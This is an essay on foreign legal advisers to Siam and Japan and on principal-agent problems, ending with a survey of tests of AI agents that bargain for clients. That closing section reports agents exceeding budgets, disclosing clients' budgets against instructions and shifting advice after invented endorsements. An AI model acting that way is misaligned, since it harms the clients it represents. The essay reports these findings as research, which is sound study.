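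Sayre took a risk with the note, because it made part of the treaty depend on a trial he could not control. But he was about to go to London, and he told Prince Traidos, now foreign minister, that Siam needed a signed French treaty to persuade the other Europeans.

### Two weeks in London

Britain had the most trade with Siam and had refused talks on jurisdiction since 1919. Sayre expected to need social connections in Britain, and friends arranged for him to see Austen Chamberlain, the foreign secretary. Oblas dates their interviews to 23 and 24 February, but Suthiwartnarueput places the first on the 24th.

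Chamberlain said that America could be generous because its trade in Siam was so small. Britain would let the import duty rise from 3 to 5 per cent, but would not grant tariff autonomy. It would keep its existing legal rights until five years after the codes were complete and then consider giving them up.

Sayre answered that the American terms would protect British subjects better. If a Siamese merchant had sued an old British teak company over a contract in 1930, the consul could not have taken over the case under the treaty of 1909. His power ended for each area of law when Siam enacted a code covering it, and Siam enacted its law of contracts in 1929. Under the American terms he could have taken over such cases until five years after Siam enacted the last code. Britain would lose its guarantee of European legal advisers in court, but Sayre said Siam did not intend to dismiss them, and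 many were British.

Sayre argued that high duties would hurt Siam's farmers more than British merchants, because Siam was a farming country that wanted cheap manufactured goods. He added that Siam would discuss a separate commercial agreement if Britain was still worried. Chamberlain admitted that he now saw the matter differently. He wrote to a colleague on 25 February that there was a good deal to be said for the proposal, so Sayre's account is not the only evidence that Chamberlain changed his mind.

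The terms that Devawongse had feared would put Britain off thus became Sayre's main argument for a British treaty.

Chamberlain sent Sayre on to the officials. Over the next few days Sayre saw Victor Wellesley, a senior Foreign Office official, then the heads of its Far Eastern Department, and two days later an under-secretary at the Board of Trade. On 28 February he reported to Bangkok on the officials' "entire ignorance of the real Siamese situation". On 4 March the director of the Far Eastern Department told him over lunch that the government would probably agree to negotiate. On the 5th he persuaded Board of Trade officials at an informal meeting, and on the 6th he argued the case before the Foreign Office, the Board of Trade, the Colonial Office and the India Office together. Phya Prabha, by then Siam's minister in London, wired home that Britain had consented.

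By the end of March the two sides had drafts, and Sayre wrote that the British had "given us every single thing for which I strove". In June, though, Robert Greg, the British minister in Bangkok, sent London a list of objections. Sayre hurried back from The Hague and persuaded officials to drop most of them. Siam promised in separate notes to keep a reasonable number of European legal advisers, some of them British, and to employ an English lawyer at its law school. Chamberlain's government signed on 14 July 1925.

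### What the treaties left in place

| Treaty | Courts | When the consul could take over a case | Import duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1920; Japan, 1924 | Ordinary Siamese courts | Until five years after all the codes, except in the Dika Court | Free once all the powers agreed without a price |
| France, 1925 | International courts for French citizens and some Asian subjects until the codes were complete, ordinary courts for the rest | Citizens: until five years after the codes. Asian subjects in the international courts: no later than the codes. Others: never | As in the American treaty |
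| Britain, 1925 | Ordinary Siamese courts | As in the American treaty | As in the American treaty, but at most 5 per cent on listed goods for ten years |

The listed goods were most of Britain's exports to Siam, so on most of its trade Britain got the 5 per cent ceiling that Chamberlain had first offered. Siam gained the right to set its own duties on other imports and an end date for the ceiling. Sayre's claim to have won everything he strove for was therefore more accurate about the courts than about the duties.

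The Netherlands had signed in June. Spain, Portugal, Denmark and Sweden followed by the end of 1925, and Italy, Belgium and Norway in 1926. Siam could not use its new freedom to set tariffs until all of them had ratified. Its higher tariff took effect in March 1927, more than six years after the American treaty.

### How much was Sayre's work

One admirer wrote to Sayre in 1927 that "alone you had to match minds with the trained cunning of Europe". Numnonda's account, which cites two articles that Sayre published in 1927 and 1928, is nearly as flattering. It describes Siam at the end of 1923 as no nearer its goal in practice than before the American treaty, and does not mention Charoon.

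Oblas, who used the Siamese foreign ministry's files, gives a different account of the negotiations with France. Oblas says Charoon ran them alone from 1919 to 1923 and obtained the key French proposal, so that only the wording remained to be settled when Sayre arrived. The dates support this account, since France agreed to the American model in June 1923 and Harvard's law dean recommended Sayre to the Siamese only in July.

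Suthiwartnarueput, who worked from Sayre's private papers and talked to him, writes that Sayre found the two sides sharply divided over what several clauses meant, and that he and Pila had to hold new talks. The two accounts are compatible because disputes over wording can be serious, as Siam had learned from its secret convention with Britain. Charoon and Pila probably deserve the credit for France's decision to give up its privileges, and Sayre for protecting the terms and getting a signature after the assault.

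Sayre did more to change Britain's policy than anyone else. He reported that Foreign Office officials told him they had meant to keep Britain's rights until the codes were complete, and that nobody was more surprised by the change than they were. But even in this he relied on other people's work. He offered Chamberlain the terms that James, Phya Prabha and Charoon had settled with the Americans, and the temporary ceiling on duties was close to what Phya Buri had suggested in Paris in 1919.

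Several of these Siamese diplomats had also trained in the adviser's office. Prince Traidos spent three years there as an apprentice, and Charoon, Phya Prabha and Phya Buri began as student assistants.

Kenneth Young, a former American ambassador to Thailand, thought Siam used American advisers as bait for Western governments, but Oblas disagrees. Westengard approached Washington on his own initiative, and in early 1919 Charoon wanted to send a Siamese negotiator who could make a "social splash" there. When Charoon later asked for James instead, Devawongse at first said no. The advisers' nationality probably helped in Washington, but it does not seem to have been part of a plan, and it cannot explain Chamberlain's change of mind.

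### The last rights, 1935–1939

Siam brought its remaining codes into force on 1 October 1935, and the international courts closed the same day. Foreign consuls could still take over cases until October 1940, though they had hardly ever done so. Siam's delegates told the peace conference in 1919 that British consuls had taken over three cases between 1883 and 1909 and none afterwards.

On 5 November 1936 Siam gave all the treaty powers a year's notice that it was ending the treaties of the 1920s. It was unclear whether the consuls' right would lapse with the treaties. Siam avoided the legal question by asking the powers to give up the right, which it called "theoretical and unused".

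Sayre was by then an American assistant secretary of state. The American reply to Siam's notice, in the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Siamese Minister (Abhibal Rajamaitre)*, mentions the minister's recent talks with Sayre about Siam's draft. The hardest point with the Americans was land ownership. They wanted their citizens to be able to own land on the same terms as Siamese people, but Siam feared that Japan would claim the same right and settle farmers in Siam. The two governments agreed that Siam would give the right only to Americans from states that allowed Siamese people to own land.

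The United States was the fifth country to sign a new treaty in 1937, on 13 November, and it kept its right to take over cases until the treaty came into force in October 1938. Numnonda nevertheless says that America took the lead "as always". Koompirochana (1972), in *Siam in British Foreign Policy 1855-1938*, says Britain led. Britain gave up its right on the day it signed, 23 November 1937, and asked only that Siam put before its National Assembly a law on which country's rules applied in cases involving foreigners. The new British treaty also dropped the 5 per cent ceiling. The other powers followed Britain on jurisdiction, and France, the last to ratify, did so on 27 January 1939.

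## What kept the advisers loyal, and how much they changed

By 1939, when the last consular privileges in Siam ended, foreign lawyers had worked for the Japanese and Siamese governments for more than sixty years. Both governments hired them because few people at home knew European law. That lack of knowledge also meant that few could tell whether an adviser was doing the work well or whose interests he was serving.

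### Differing interests and unequal knowledge

Economists call this the principal–agent problem. The principal gives the agent a task to carry out on the principal's behalf. Eisenhardt (1989) explains in *Agency Theory*, a review of the research, that the problem arises when the two want different things and the principal finds it difficult or expensive to check what the agent is doing. Both conditions are necessary, because a client has no such problem if he can check everything his lawyer does or if the lawyer wants exactly what he wants.

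Unequal knowledge between employer and adviser causes problems before and after hiring. A candidate may claim skills he does not have, which economists call adverse selection. Once hired, he may put in less effort than he promised, which they call moral hazard. Siamese ministers worried more that an adviser would serve someone else's interests.

In 1904 Edward Strobel told King Chulalongkorn that if Siam refused French terms, France would come back with harsher ones. The King had no way of testing this. An adviser who wanted to please France would have said the same thing, so the King could not tell from the advice whether Strobel was doing so. Oblas records that the French government had decorated Strobel for helping to settle a claim against Chile. This comes from Siamese foreign ministry files, so his employers probably knew. Strobel later got France to give up part of its jurisdiction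 in Siam, and nothing suggests that he favoured France.

*Agency Theory*, a review by Zhang and Papagiannidis (2025), lists contracts, incentives and monitoring as the usual remedies. Eisenhardt distinguishes between paying an agent for results and paying him for his conduct. Paying for results gives him a reason to succeed, but it also makes him bear the risk of events he cannot control, and a treaty depended more on the cabinets in Paris and London than on any adviser. It was also easier to see that Siam had signed a treaty than to judge whether the treaty was good, so a bonus for each signature would have rewarded Strobel for giving up land quickly.

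Japan and Siam therefore mostly paid salaries. A salaried adviser had no financial reason to sign a bad treaty or to hold out for a better one, so much depended on choosing the right man and then watching him.

### Choosing a nationality

Siam first considered a candidate's nationality. Numnonda quotes King Chulalongkorn's reasoning in 1891 that a British adviser would worry the French and a French adviser would worry the British, but with someone from a neutral country "things will be easier". The King was thinking at least as much about how Britain and France would react as about the adviser's sympathies.

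Jintrawet's *On His Majesty's Foreign Service* (2021) reports that when Phya Suriya, the Siamese minister in Paris, looked for a successor to Gustave Rolin-Jaequemyns in 1902, he wanted someone whose country had few political or economic interests in Siam. He considered a Dutchman but decided against him. According to Oblas, Suriya thought the man would be too self-centred and the Dutch too friendly with the French, and suspected that he would conspire with France for personal gain.

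Suriya expected an American to be honest and loyal because the United States had opposed the other powers' encroachments on Chinese territory. That is weak evidence of one lawyer's character, but Suriya also had a more practical reason for wanting an American. The United States had become an Asian power by defeating Spain, its influence would probably grow, and an American adviser might win its sympathy for Siam.

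The two reasons are hard to reconcile, because a country with no interests in Siam gives its citizens little reason to betray Siam but also has little reason to help it. The King had found this with Belgium, which was harmless and could do nothing for him. Suriya hoped for a country that wanted nothing from Siam but might still speak up for it.

The Finance Ministry's advisers are a useful comparison because they were British. Brown (1978), in *British Financial Advisers in Siam in the Reign of King Chulalongkorn*, finds that one of them, Rivett-Carnac, a former Indian government accountant, sometimes tried to advance British interests, possibly at Siam's expense. In August 1902 he suggested to the finance minister that Siam split its first foreign loan between London and Paris if it could. The following March he told the Foreign Office in London that he would have to "make a show of inviting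 international competition", but would do his utmost to place the loan in London.

Prince Devawongse, the Siamese foreign minister, had apparently guessed as much. In December 1902 he insisted that Suriya closely supervise everything Rivett-Carnac did about the loan in Europe. In June 1904 the ministers asked Strobel for an opinion on the loan. Brown thinks they clearly chose him because American banks had shown no interest in it, he did not belong to the Finance Ministry, and he had not yet taken a position.

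This only partly supports Suriya's rule. Rivett-Carnac's predecessor and successor, Mitchell-Innes and Williamson, were also British, and Brown finds that they rarely, if ever, went beyond their duties. Rivett-Carnac himself was basically loyal, in Brown's view, and his schemes failed partly because British officials distrusted him too. In early 1902 he kept asking the King to send him to India and the European capitals to discuss his own plan to make Siam neutral, so some of what looked like patriotism was probably ambition.

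Japan could not apply Suriya's rule so strictly, because the lawyers it wanted came from Western treaty powers. Gustave Boissonade opposed the use of foreign judges in 1887, though his countrymen stood to gain from it. Henry Denison had prosecuted cases in an American consular court. Owen Denny and Durham Stevens were both Americans employed by the Korean government, but only Denny served its interests.

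### Contracts, pay and honours

Strobel's first contract was for two years, at £3,000 a year with a house. Wolcott Pitkin and Francis Sayre signed for one year each, and Boissonade's early contracts in Japan ran for three years. A short contract gave the employer a regular chance to let an adviser go without the scandal of dismissing him.

An employer cannot easily threaten not to renew a contract if the adviser is hard to replace, and Siam had taken about two years to replace Rolin-Jaequemyns. Numnonda reports that Strobel went home on leave twice in about four years, for almost twelve months each time, and that government offices put off important questions until he came back. In 1905 the King wrote in a draft letter to Devawongse that Strobel "seems indispensable to us".

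The Siamese did not much like changing advisers either. Devawongse wrote to Eldon James in 1923 that they preferred a man who knew them well to one who would be "new to everything in Siam". James stayed for five years. Raymond Stevens, an American lawyer and former congressman who became adviser in 1926, stayed for nine. Denison stayed in Tokyo for 34 years.

The job an adviser could go back to may have mattered more to his loyalty than the length of his contract. Most of the Americans in Bangkok could expect to teach or practise law at home, and Harvard had no reason to reward a professor for pleasing France, so an adviser could give unwelcome advice without much risk to his career. In Korea, by contrast, Durham Stevens depended on the Japanese Foreign Ministry for his career.

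The salaries were high enough to give an adviser something to lose, but there is little evidence that money decided anyone's conduct. Honours are better documented. When the King heard in November 1907 that Strobel was ill, he visited him at home for nearly two hours rather than let him come to the palace, and gave him a watch made from a gold 100-franc coin. Strobel died two months later, and the King went to his cremation, the first foreigner's funeral he had attended. Custom allowed the King to light the pyre from his own pavilion, with an electric spark along a silver fuse, but he had the apparatus taken away, walked up the steps and lit the fire by hand.

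Jens Westengard, and later Sayre, received the noble title Phya Kalyan Maitri, which Oblas translates as "the beautiful in friendship". When James was leaving, he told Devawongse that his wife wanted to buy a teak table in their government house. The prince refused to sell it and gave it to her instead.

These gifts came after the work, so they cannot have been payment for it, but they may have influenced the next adviser. Westengard told James in February 1918 that James's great duty would be to work for Siam's independence. According to Numnonda, James wrote that he had come out full of enthusiasm about joining a "very distinguished line" of American advisers.

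Advisers also helped choose one another. Westengard recruited Pitkin, both of them recommended James, and Sayre and James agreed on Raymond Stevens. This dealt with part of the knowledge problem, since lawyers could judge a lawyer's skill better than a Siamese diplomat could. It also meant Siam relied on a small circle of Americans, mostly from Harvard, to vouch for their friends. Pitkin, whom Numnonda considers the least successful of the three General Advisers he compares, was recruited this way.

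### Other people's advice

The advisers had no power to give orders. J. G. D. Campbell, an Englishman who advised Siam's education department from 1899 to 1901, wrote that in Siam "an adviser is an adviser, and nothing else". His minister had to approve any new scheme he proposed, and an important one might need approval from the cabinet or the King. Edward Michell, an earlier legal adviser, complained after leaving that the government had rarely acted on his advice.

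An adviser whom the King trusted could still have great influence. Strobel could see the King without going through a minister, and he dealt with the foreign legations himself. The rule against executive power protected Siam only if whoever made the decision also got information from someone other than the adviser.

Sometimes the adviser acted as a check on the government's own ministers. Jintrawet argues that after the French crisis of 1893 the King lost confidence in his foreign minister, Devawongse, and relied more on Prince Damrong and the General Adviser, Rolin-Jaequemyns. The King complained that writing to the foreign ministry was like throwing a ball at a wall, because only the ball came back. When Rolin-Jaequemyns died, the King lamented that nobody was left with enough legal knowledge to make Devawongse listen.

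This gave the King more than one source of advice, but his sources were not always independent. Damrong had recruited Rolin-Jaequemyns, and Jintrawet says Damrong and Strobel planned the French treaties of 1904 and 1907 together. The arrangement worked better when the advisers came from different countries and ministries, as with the loan of 1904. Japan had done something similar in 1879, when officials learned from Robert Beadon's opinion on juries that Boissonade's was not the only expert view.

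The most lasting remedy was to train local officials in the adviser's own office. After 1917 the office in Siam had a staff of ten or twelve young Siamese diplomats. By then, earlier assistants such as Prince Charoon and Phya Buri could read a treaty draft for themselves, and at the Paris meeting of 1919 James, a lawyer, was one of several people who understood the question. In Tokyo, Shidehara Kijūrō similarly learned drafting from Denison. The other precautions made it more likely that an adviser shared his employer's aims, while training, which took about twenty years, reduced the employer's need to take the adviser's word.

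### An American minister's complaint

The strongest evidence of an adviser's loyalty is an American diplomat's complaint about Westengard, who had been in charge of hiring foreigners for the Siamese government and left for Harvard in the summer of 1915. On 3 March 1916 William Hornibrook, the American minister in Bangkok, wrote to the secretary of state that the government, with at least Westengard's tacit approval, had drastically cut the number of Americans in its service and replaced them with British or French subjects. He counted 177 British appointments during Westengard's time in office. Westengard had given the American legation neither information nor support, and had even recommended abolishing the title of General Adviser, which only Americans had held since 1903. Hornibrook concluded that Westengard was more a liability than an asset to American interests.

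Some of Hornibrook's complaint should be discounted, because much of it probably came from legation files or gossip. The U.S. Department of State's *William Harrison Hornibrook* shows that he presented his credentials on 31 May 1915, about eleven weeks before Westengard left Siamese service on 14 August. There may also have been few Americans to replace, since a British count found only four in Siamese service in 1907.

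Hornibrook's letter also leaves open the possibility that Westengard was serving Britain. Ralph Paget, the British negotiator, had insisted on dealing with him during the talks that led to the treaty of 1909. But Westengard had refused to give Paget a written promise to hire British judges, and some later British appointments followed from Siam's promises in that treaty. Westengard also spent years trying to persuade his own government to put Americans under Siamese courts, and he kept trying after he left Siam's service. His widow wrote to Devawongse that his gaze was always turned towards Siam. Her letter is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with Hornibrook's complaint.

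### A smaller office

King Vajiravudh abolished the title of General Adviser. Pitkin, who had taken over as Acting General Adviser, became Adviser in Foreign Affairs, a change that Numnonda dates to 1916 in one article and 1917 in another. Pitkin protested in December 1915 that the office would lose prestige and, with it, some influence over the great powers. Hornibrook also objected, and in February 1916 the State Department asked Siam to keep the title.

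The King did not give way. He believed that a General Adviser should be the oldest of the foreign advisers and should already have held high office, or the others would "feel uneasy in their minds". Pitkin, who was 35, signed for a second year under the lesser title.

Nationalism had much to do with it. The King had asked in print what good education was to the Siamese if they were "not to be anything but underlings". From 1915 the government gradually moved foreigners out of executive posts and into advisory ones, where it often ignored their advice or did not ask for it. Numnonda adds that foreign legations, especially the British, wanted the American post abolished, so the King was not resisting every foreign government.

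Devawongse's ministry assured the Americans that the adviser's duties and influence would stay the same, but they shrank. Strobel's method had centred on personal contact with the foreign legations, which the adviser was no longer supposed to maintain. In 1933 the foreign minister said, "We do not need any adviser." The last American in the post, Frederick Dolbeare, had little to do and resigned in 1940.

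Siam could therefore reduce an adviser's powers even when he and his own government objected, which Korea could not do with Durham Stevens. But by 1916 Siam had settled its borders with France and Britain and trained its own diplomats. The King never tried to reduce Strobel's powers in 1907, while Strobel was in the middle of negotiations, which would have been a harder test of who was in control.

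### Bait, or a lawyer?

In a 1969 article, Kenneth Young described the American advisers as bait. He quoted *Measure for Measure*, where a man tempted by a virtuous woman accuses the devil of using saints as bait to catch a saint. In Young's view, Siam caught the Western nations with an adviser who shared their manners and methods.

Oblas answers that the relationship was closer to that of a lawyer and client. The adviser drafted proposals, analysed the other side's replies, revised clauses, argued the case and gave his opinion on policy, but the government decided what to do. Siam had to meet Western legal standards to get rid of the old treaties, so it hired a Western lawyer.

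The change of title is Oblas's best argument, because a government that kept an American to please Washington would hardly have lowered his rank after Washington asked it not to. Sayre's European mission, which began with his resignation, does not look like something planned long in advance either.

Oblas's own documents nevertheless support a weaker version of Young's view. Suriya wrote in 1902 that appointing an American would gain American sympathy. Ransford Miller, the head of the State Department's Far Eastern bureau, told Westengard that the American government was all the more eager to help because an "American like yourself" held such an important post. In 1919 Phya Prabha wanted Siam to put its case to influential Americans, as Westengard had done. So Siamese diplomats knew that the adviser's nationality was useful and sometimes hoped to use it, though Oblas is probably right that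 this was never the plan behind treaty revision.

Calling the adviser a lawyer explains what he did better than it explains why Siam preferred Americans. It also fits Strobel imperfectly, because in dealing with the Malay states he told the other side what Siam might give up before he had asked Siam, which a lawyer does not normally do.

### What the advisers achieved

| Adviser | Aim | Gain | Price or loss | Who else did the work |
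|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boissonade, Japan | Modern codes and independent courts | Two criminal codes; stronger opposition to foreign judges in 1887 | Civil code never came into force; treaty revision waited until 1894 | Mitsukuri and Japanese drafters; two ministers who opposed the 1887 plan |
| Denison, Japan | End of the unequal treaties, then control of Korea | Equal treaties by 1911; Russian acceptance of Japan's position in Korea | Japan opened its interior to foreigners; Koreans lost their independence | Mutsu, Aoki, Komura |
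| Rolin-Jaequemyns, Siam | Safe borders and courts that foreigners would accept | First modern codes; Japan's promise to give up its jurisdiction after reforms | Left bank of the Mekong; British veto on concessions in the Malay Peninsula | Damrong, Devawongse, Belgian lawyers, Tokichi Masao |
| Strobel and Westengard, Siam | Settled borders and more authority over foreigners | French troops out of Chantabun; Siamese courts for British subjects and for France's Asian subjects | Western-bank lands, three Cambodian provinces, four Malay states | The King, Damrong, Devawongse; Padoux and Masao on the penal code |
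| James, Siam | End of foreign privileges without paying in land | American treaty of 1920 | American consul could take over cases until five years after the codes | Phya Prabha, Charoon, Phya Buri; President Wilson |
| Sayre, Siam | The same from Europe | Treaties with ten European countries | 5 per cent ceiling on most British goods for ten years; posts for French and British lawyers | Charoon, Phya Prabha, Phya Buri; James's American terms |

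The last column makes it hard to say how much any one adviser changed. Brown suggests calling an adviser powerful only if he persuaded the government to adopt an important policy against its ministers' wishes. The economist James Ingram had called the British financial adviser one of the most powerful men in the Siamese government until about 1930, but Brown replies that Ingram had seen only the advisers' papers. Siamese records show, for example, that the ministers alone decided to leave the silver standard in 1902, although Rivett-Carnac had argued for the change almost since he arrived in 1899.

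Strobel changed his employers' minds at least twice. He persuaded a reluctant government to accept the French terms of 1904, and later won the King over to an exchange that many princes disliked. James needed the help of three Siamese diplomats to persuade Devawongse to accept the American treaty. In 1912 Westengard urged Devawongse to take an American offer, but Devawongse refused. Denison hardly ever needed to change a minister's mind, which may be why his ministers kept him so long.

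Brown's test guards against giving advisers too much credit. Sayre's reputation rested largely on his own papers and articles until Oblas used the Siamese files, and Denison burned the drafts that could have shown how much he contributed to the 1903 telegram to Russia. But the test misses what an adviser could do when he and the government already agreed.

Much of what the advisers changed was treaty wording. James and Phya Prabha got a time limit written into the American consul's right to take over cases, so Siam did not have to bargain for its end later. The advisers also affected timing. Sayre got France to sign in February 1925, although France would have preferred to wait for the result of the Rajburi trial, so he had a French treaty to show in London.

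The Americans also had access that Siamese diplomats found harder to get. Lawyers dominated American foreign policy in these years, and Jintrawet notes that all but one of the secretaries of state from 1897 to 1920 belonged to the American Society of International Law. A Harvard law professor could talk to them as a colleague. Westengard's success with the Presbyterian mission board in 1909 depended on the missionaries trusting Siam's promise of proper land deeds, and an American lawyer was well placed to reassure them.

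### Aims and force

No adviser persuaded a strong state to give up something it badly wanted. Rolin-Jaequemyns was probably the most distinguished lawyer among them, but he could neither keep France off the left bank of the Mekong nor bring it to arbitration. Sayre changed Chamberlain's mind in 1925, but Chamberlain gave up legal rights that consuls hardly used and kept the low duties that British exporters cared about.

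Force could also quickly achieve what the advisers spent years asking for. Siam declared war on Germany and Austria-Hungary in 1917. Suthiwartnarueput records that Germany, Austria and Hungary gave up all their subjects' legal privileges in Siam in the peace treaties of 1919 and 1920. Because they had lost the war, nobody had to convince them that Siamese courts were good enough. Britain and France, Siam's allies, held out until 1925.

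The advisers in Siam were useful partly because Britain and France were rivals. Neither wanted the other in the Chao Phraya valley, and in 1896 they agreed to stay out of it. Because both powers preferred that Siam survive, it could negotiate with them, and a General Adviser from a third country could deal with both legations. Numnonda describes the Americans as mediators who knew that Siam depended on the goodwill of Britain and France. Similarly, Britain was more willing to listen to Japan's Aoki and Mutsu in 1894 because of its rivalry with Russia. Korea's advocates in 1905 had no similar rivalry to use, because Japan had just defeated Russia and neither Britain nor the United States would oppose Japan.

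The rivalry also hurt Siam. A 1902 map that Suthiwartnarueput reproduces marks a "British Sphere" and a "French Sphere of Influence", following the agreement of 1896, and both powers later took land in the regions that the agreement had left unprotected. Strobel offered Britain the Malay states within weeks of giving France the Cambodian provinces. He could get something in return for each because both powers wanted Siamese land and neither would let the other have all of it.

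## Tests of AI agents that bargain for people

King Chulalongkorn could not repeat the French talks of 1904 with a different adviser, so he never learned whether another man would have got better terms than Strobel. With AI agents, researchers can make that comparison by running the same negotiation hundreds of times and changing only the agent. AI agents are AI systems that take actions, such as bargaining or buying, instead of only answering questions. The agents in these tests follow written instructions and run on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

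Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI agents to handle supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan (2026). But almost all the controlled comparisons come from simulations, in which nobody paid for or delivered anything. The main exception is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which people handed over their own belongings. AI companies also replace their models every few months, so most of the models tested in 2025 already have successors.

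### One negotiation in numbers

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had agents haggle over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. The buyer's agent knew the retail price and its client's budget. The seller's agent also knew the wholesale cost, which another model had estimated. Each of nine models played both roles against every model, including itself.

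OpenAI's o3 bargained best overall and the much older GPT-3.5 worst. The seller's choice of agent mattered more than the buyer's. When the buyer used GPT-3.5, the average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points depending on the seller's model. When the seller used GPT-3.5, it varied by 2.6 points depending on the buyer's model.

The researchers then compared 39 negotiations that seven pairings had all completed. A buyer who used GPT-3.5 instead of DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model, paid about 2 per cent more. This is a larger share of the part of the price that can be negotiated, because most of a price covers costs that neither side can bargain away.

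Suppose a car retails for $20,000 and cost the dealer $16,000, and the buyer would pay up to the full price. The two sides then have a gain of $4,000 to divide. The table prices this invented car using the average discounts that Zhu and colleagues measured.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Discount | Price | Buyer's gain | Dealer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.11% | $18,778 | $1,222 | $2,778 |
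| Qwen-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.08% | $18,984 | $1,016 | $2,984 |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.99% | $19,402 | $598 | $3,402 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.35% | $16,530 | $3,470 | $530 |

Qwen-14B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, got a discount only one percentage point smaller than DeepSeek-R1's. The difference costs the buyer $206, which is 1 per cent of the price but 17 per cent of the buyer's gain. A buyer who uses GPT-3.5 loses about half the gain, and a dealer who uses it loses even more. Zhu and colleagues describe such a seller as earning 14 per cent less, but that figure is the fall in the price. Because the dealer's costs stay the same, the profit in this example falls by 81 per cent.

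The discounts are averages over many products and budgets, so a real car sale could turn out quite differently. The nine models are also out of date.

### Real goods, and clients who did not notice

In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave 69 of its employees $100 each to spend and let AI agents trade their belongings. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what to sell, what to buy and at what prices, and nobody could step in once trading began.

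Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead of Opus. The employees carried out the deals from only one of the all-Opus runs, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The comparison between strong and weak agents therefore involved real people's goods and asking prices, but most of the deals were never carried out.

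In the mixed runs, people represented by Opus closed about two more deals each than those represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price of about $20. One broken folding bicycle sold for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and for $65 when Opus did, with the same buyer and seller. Anthropic warns that the price effects could be overstated if Opus agents also found better opportunities.

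The clients did not seem to notice when they had the weaker agent. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, but the sample is too small to tell a moderate preference from chance. The survey showed them the results of all four runs. An ordinary client would see only one, and would probably find it even harder to spot a weaker agent.

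Anthropic sells both models, and its volunteers were colleagues trading for small sums. It has since released stronger models, but clients would have the same difficulty whenever one person's agent was more capable than the other's.

### Where a stronger model is not enough

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 simulated negotiations over a wholesale contract, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Only the buyer's agent knew whether demand would be high or low.

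Stronger models were better at finding good contracts. When two agents of the same model bargained, the three strongest models achieved 98.9 per cent of the largest possible joint gain on average, and the three weakest achieved 91.0 per cent. OpenAI's stronger model also kept more for its client. Against a seller using GPT-5.2, a buyer using GPT-5.2 got 37.9 per cent of the gain, and one using the smaller GPT-5-mini got 35.2 per cent.

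This pattern did not hold when models from different companies bargained with each other. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max found contracts about as good as those its rivals found, but when it sold to other companies' strongest models it kept only 27 per cent of the gain. Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48 per cent in the same role. A client could not have predicted this difference from the models' general ability, and would have needed to know how each one bargained as a seller.

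Instructions mattered even more in Liang and Xu's experiment, where both agents were told how much of its value a deal lost for each side with every round of delay. Among the factors that the experiment varied, these two numbers accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in how the agents divided the gain. In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect once Anthropic adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. An agent can probably use a number more easily than a request to bargain in a certain style.

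*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now old, so only the instructions differed. They met in about 120,000 simulated negotiations, and the version published in 2026 covers more than 180,000. Agents with friendly instructions reached more deals but got less out of each one than agents with assertive instructions. Two clients using the same model can therefore get quite different results depending on the instructions they give.

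AI agents seem to bargain about as well as people. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, which Google DeepMind posted in March 2026, compared language models with 216 people in the same games and found similar total gains, although the models traded more cautiously. Statistical programs built for the games did better than both.

### Budgets and instructions

A spending limit is the clearest instruction a client can give. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, buyers' agents always kept to budgets at or above the retail price but sometimes exceeded lower ones. Some of the lower budgets were below the seller's cost, so the agent should have walked away. Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B model broke its budget in 11.8 per cent of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3 per cent, while the other seven models did so in fewer than 5 per cent. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*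 gives the example of a client who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost about $1,000. The agent negotiated a discount and bought it for $900.

Later models were more careful, and by 2026 a good model rarely broke a limit it could check by arithmetic. Liang and Xu told their agents to reject any contract that would lose money. The weakest group of models, which included GPT-4o-mini, accepted such contracts in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6 per cent and the strongest group in none.

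An agent can also overspend while staying within its budget. Zhu and colleagues found that average discounts were nearly nine percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest, because agents tended to accept any price they could afford. Some agents told the seller their budget when asked, despite instructions to avoid this unless necessary, and then paid more than the retail price.

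Newer models still give away clients' information. In *Loyal Agents* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 disclosed a client's budget and lease constraints while negotiating a rental. In other scenarios, it changed its financial advice after reading invented endorsements and claims of urgency, although it had information showing that its client needed ready cash.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in negotiations where one side knew more than the other. With all five models the better-informed side did worse, although in theory it should do better. When two Opus 4.7 agents bargained and only the seller was fully informed, the buyer got about 70 per cent of the gain, and the seller did better when only the buyer was fully informed. One possible reason is that the informed agent volunteered what it knew, as GPT-5.5 had done with the rental budget.

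*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that sellers' agents that had learned the buyer's priorities could describe them accurately, but they made concessions without asking for anything in return. The seller's knowledge helped the buyer and left the seller slightly worse off.

These results depend partly on the counterparty, the side the agent negotiates with. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) criticizes earlier tests of loyalty for using another language model as the counterparty. A mild counterparty can make a careless agent look loyal because it never asks for the information the agent would have given away.

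### Shopping among many sellers

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which customers' agents looked for restaurants and contractors, and the businesses' agents answered them. Each customer's agent had to find the cheapest business that met all the customer's requirements.

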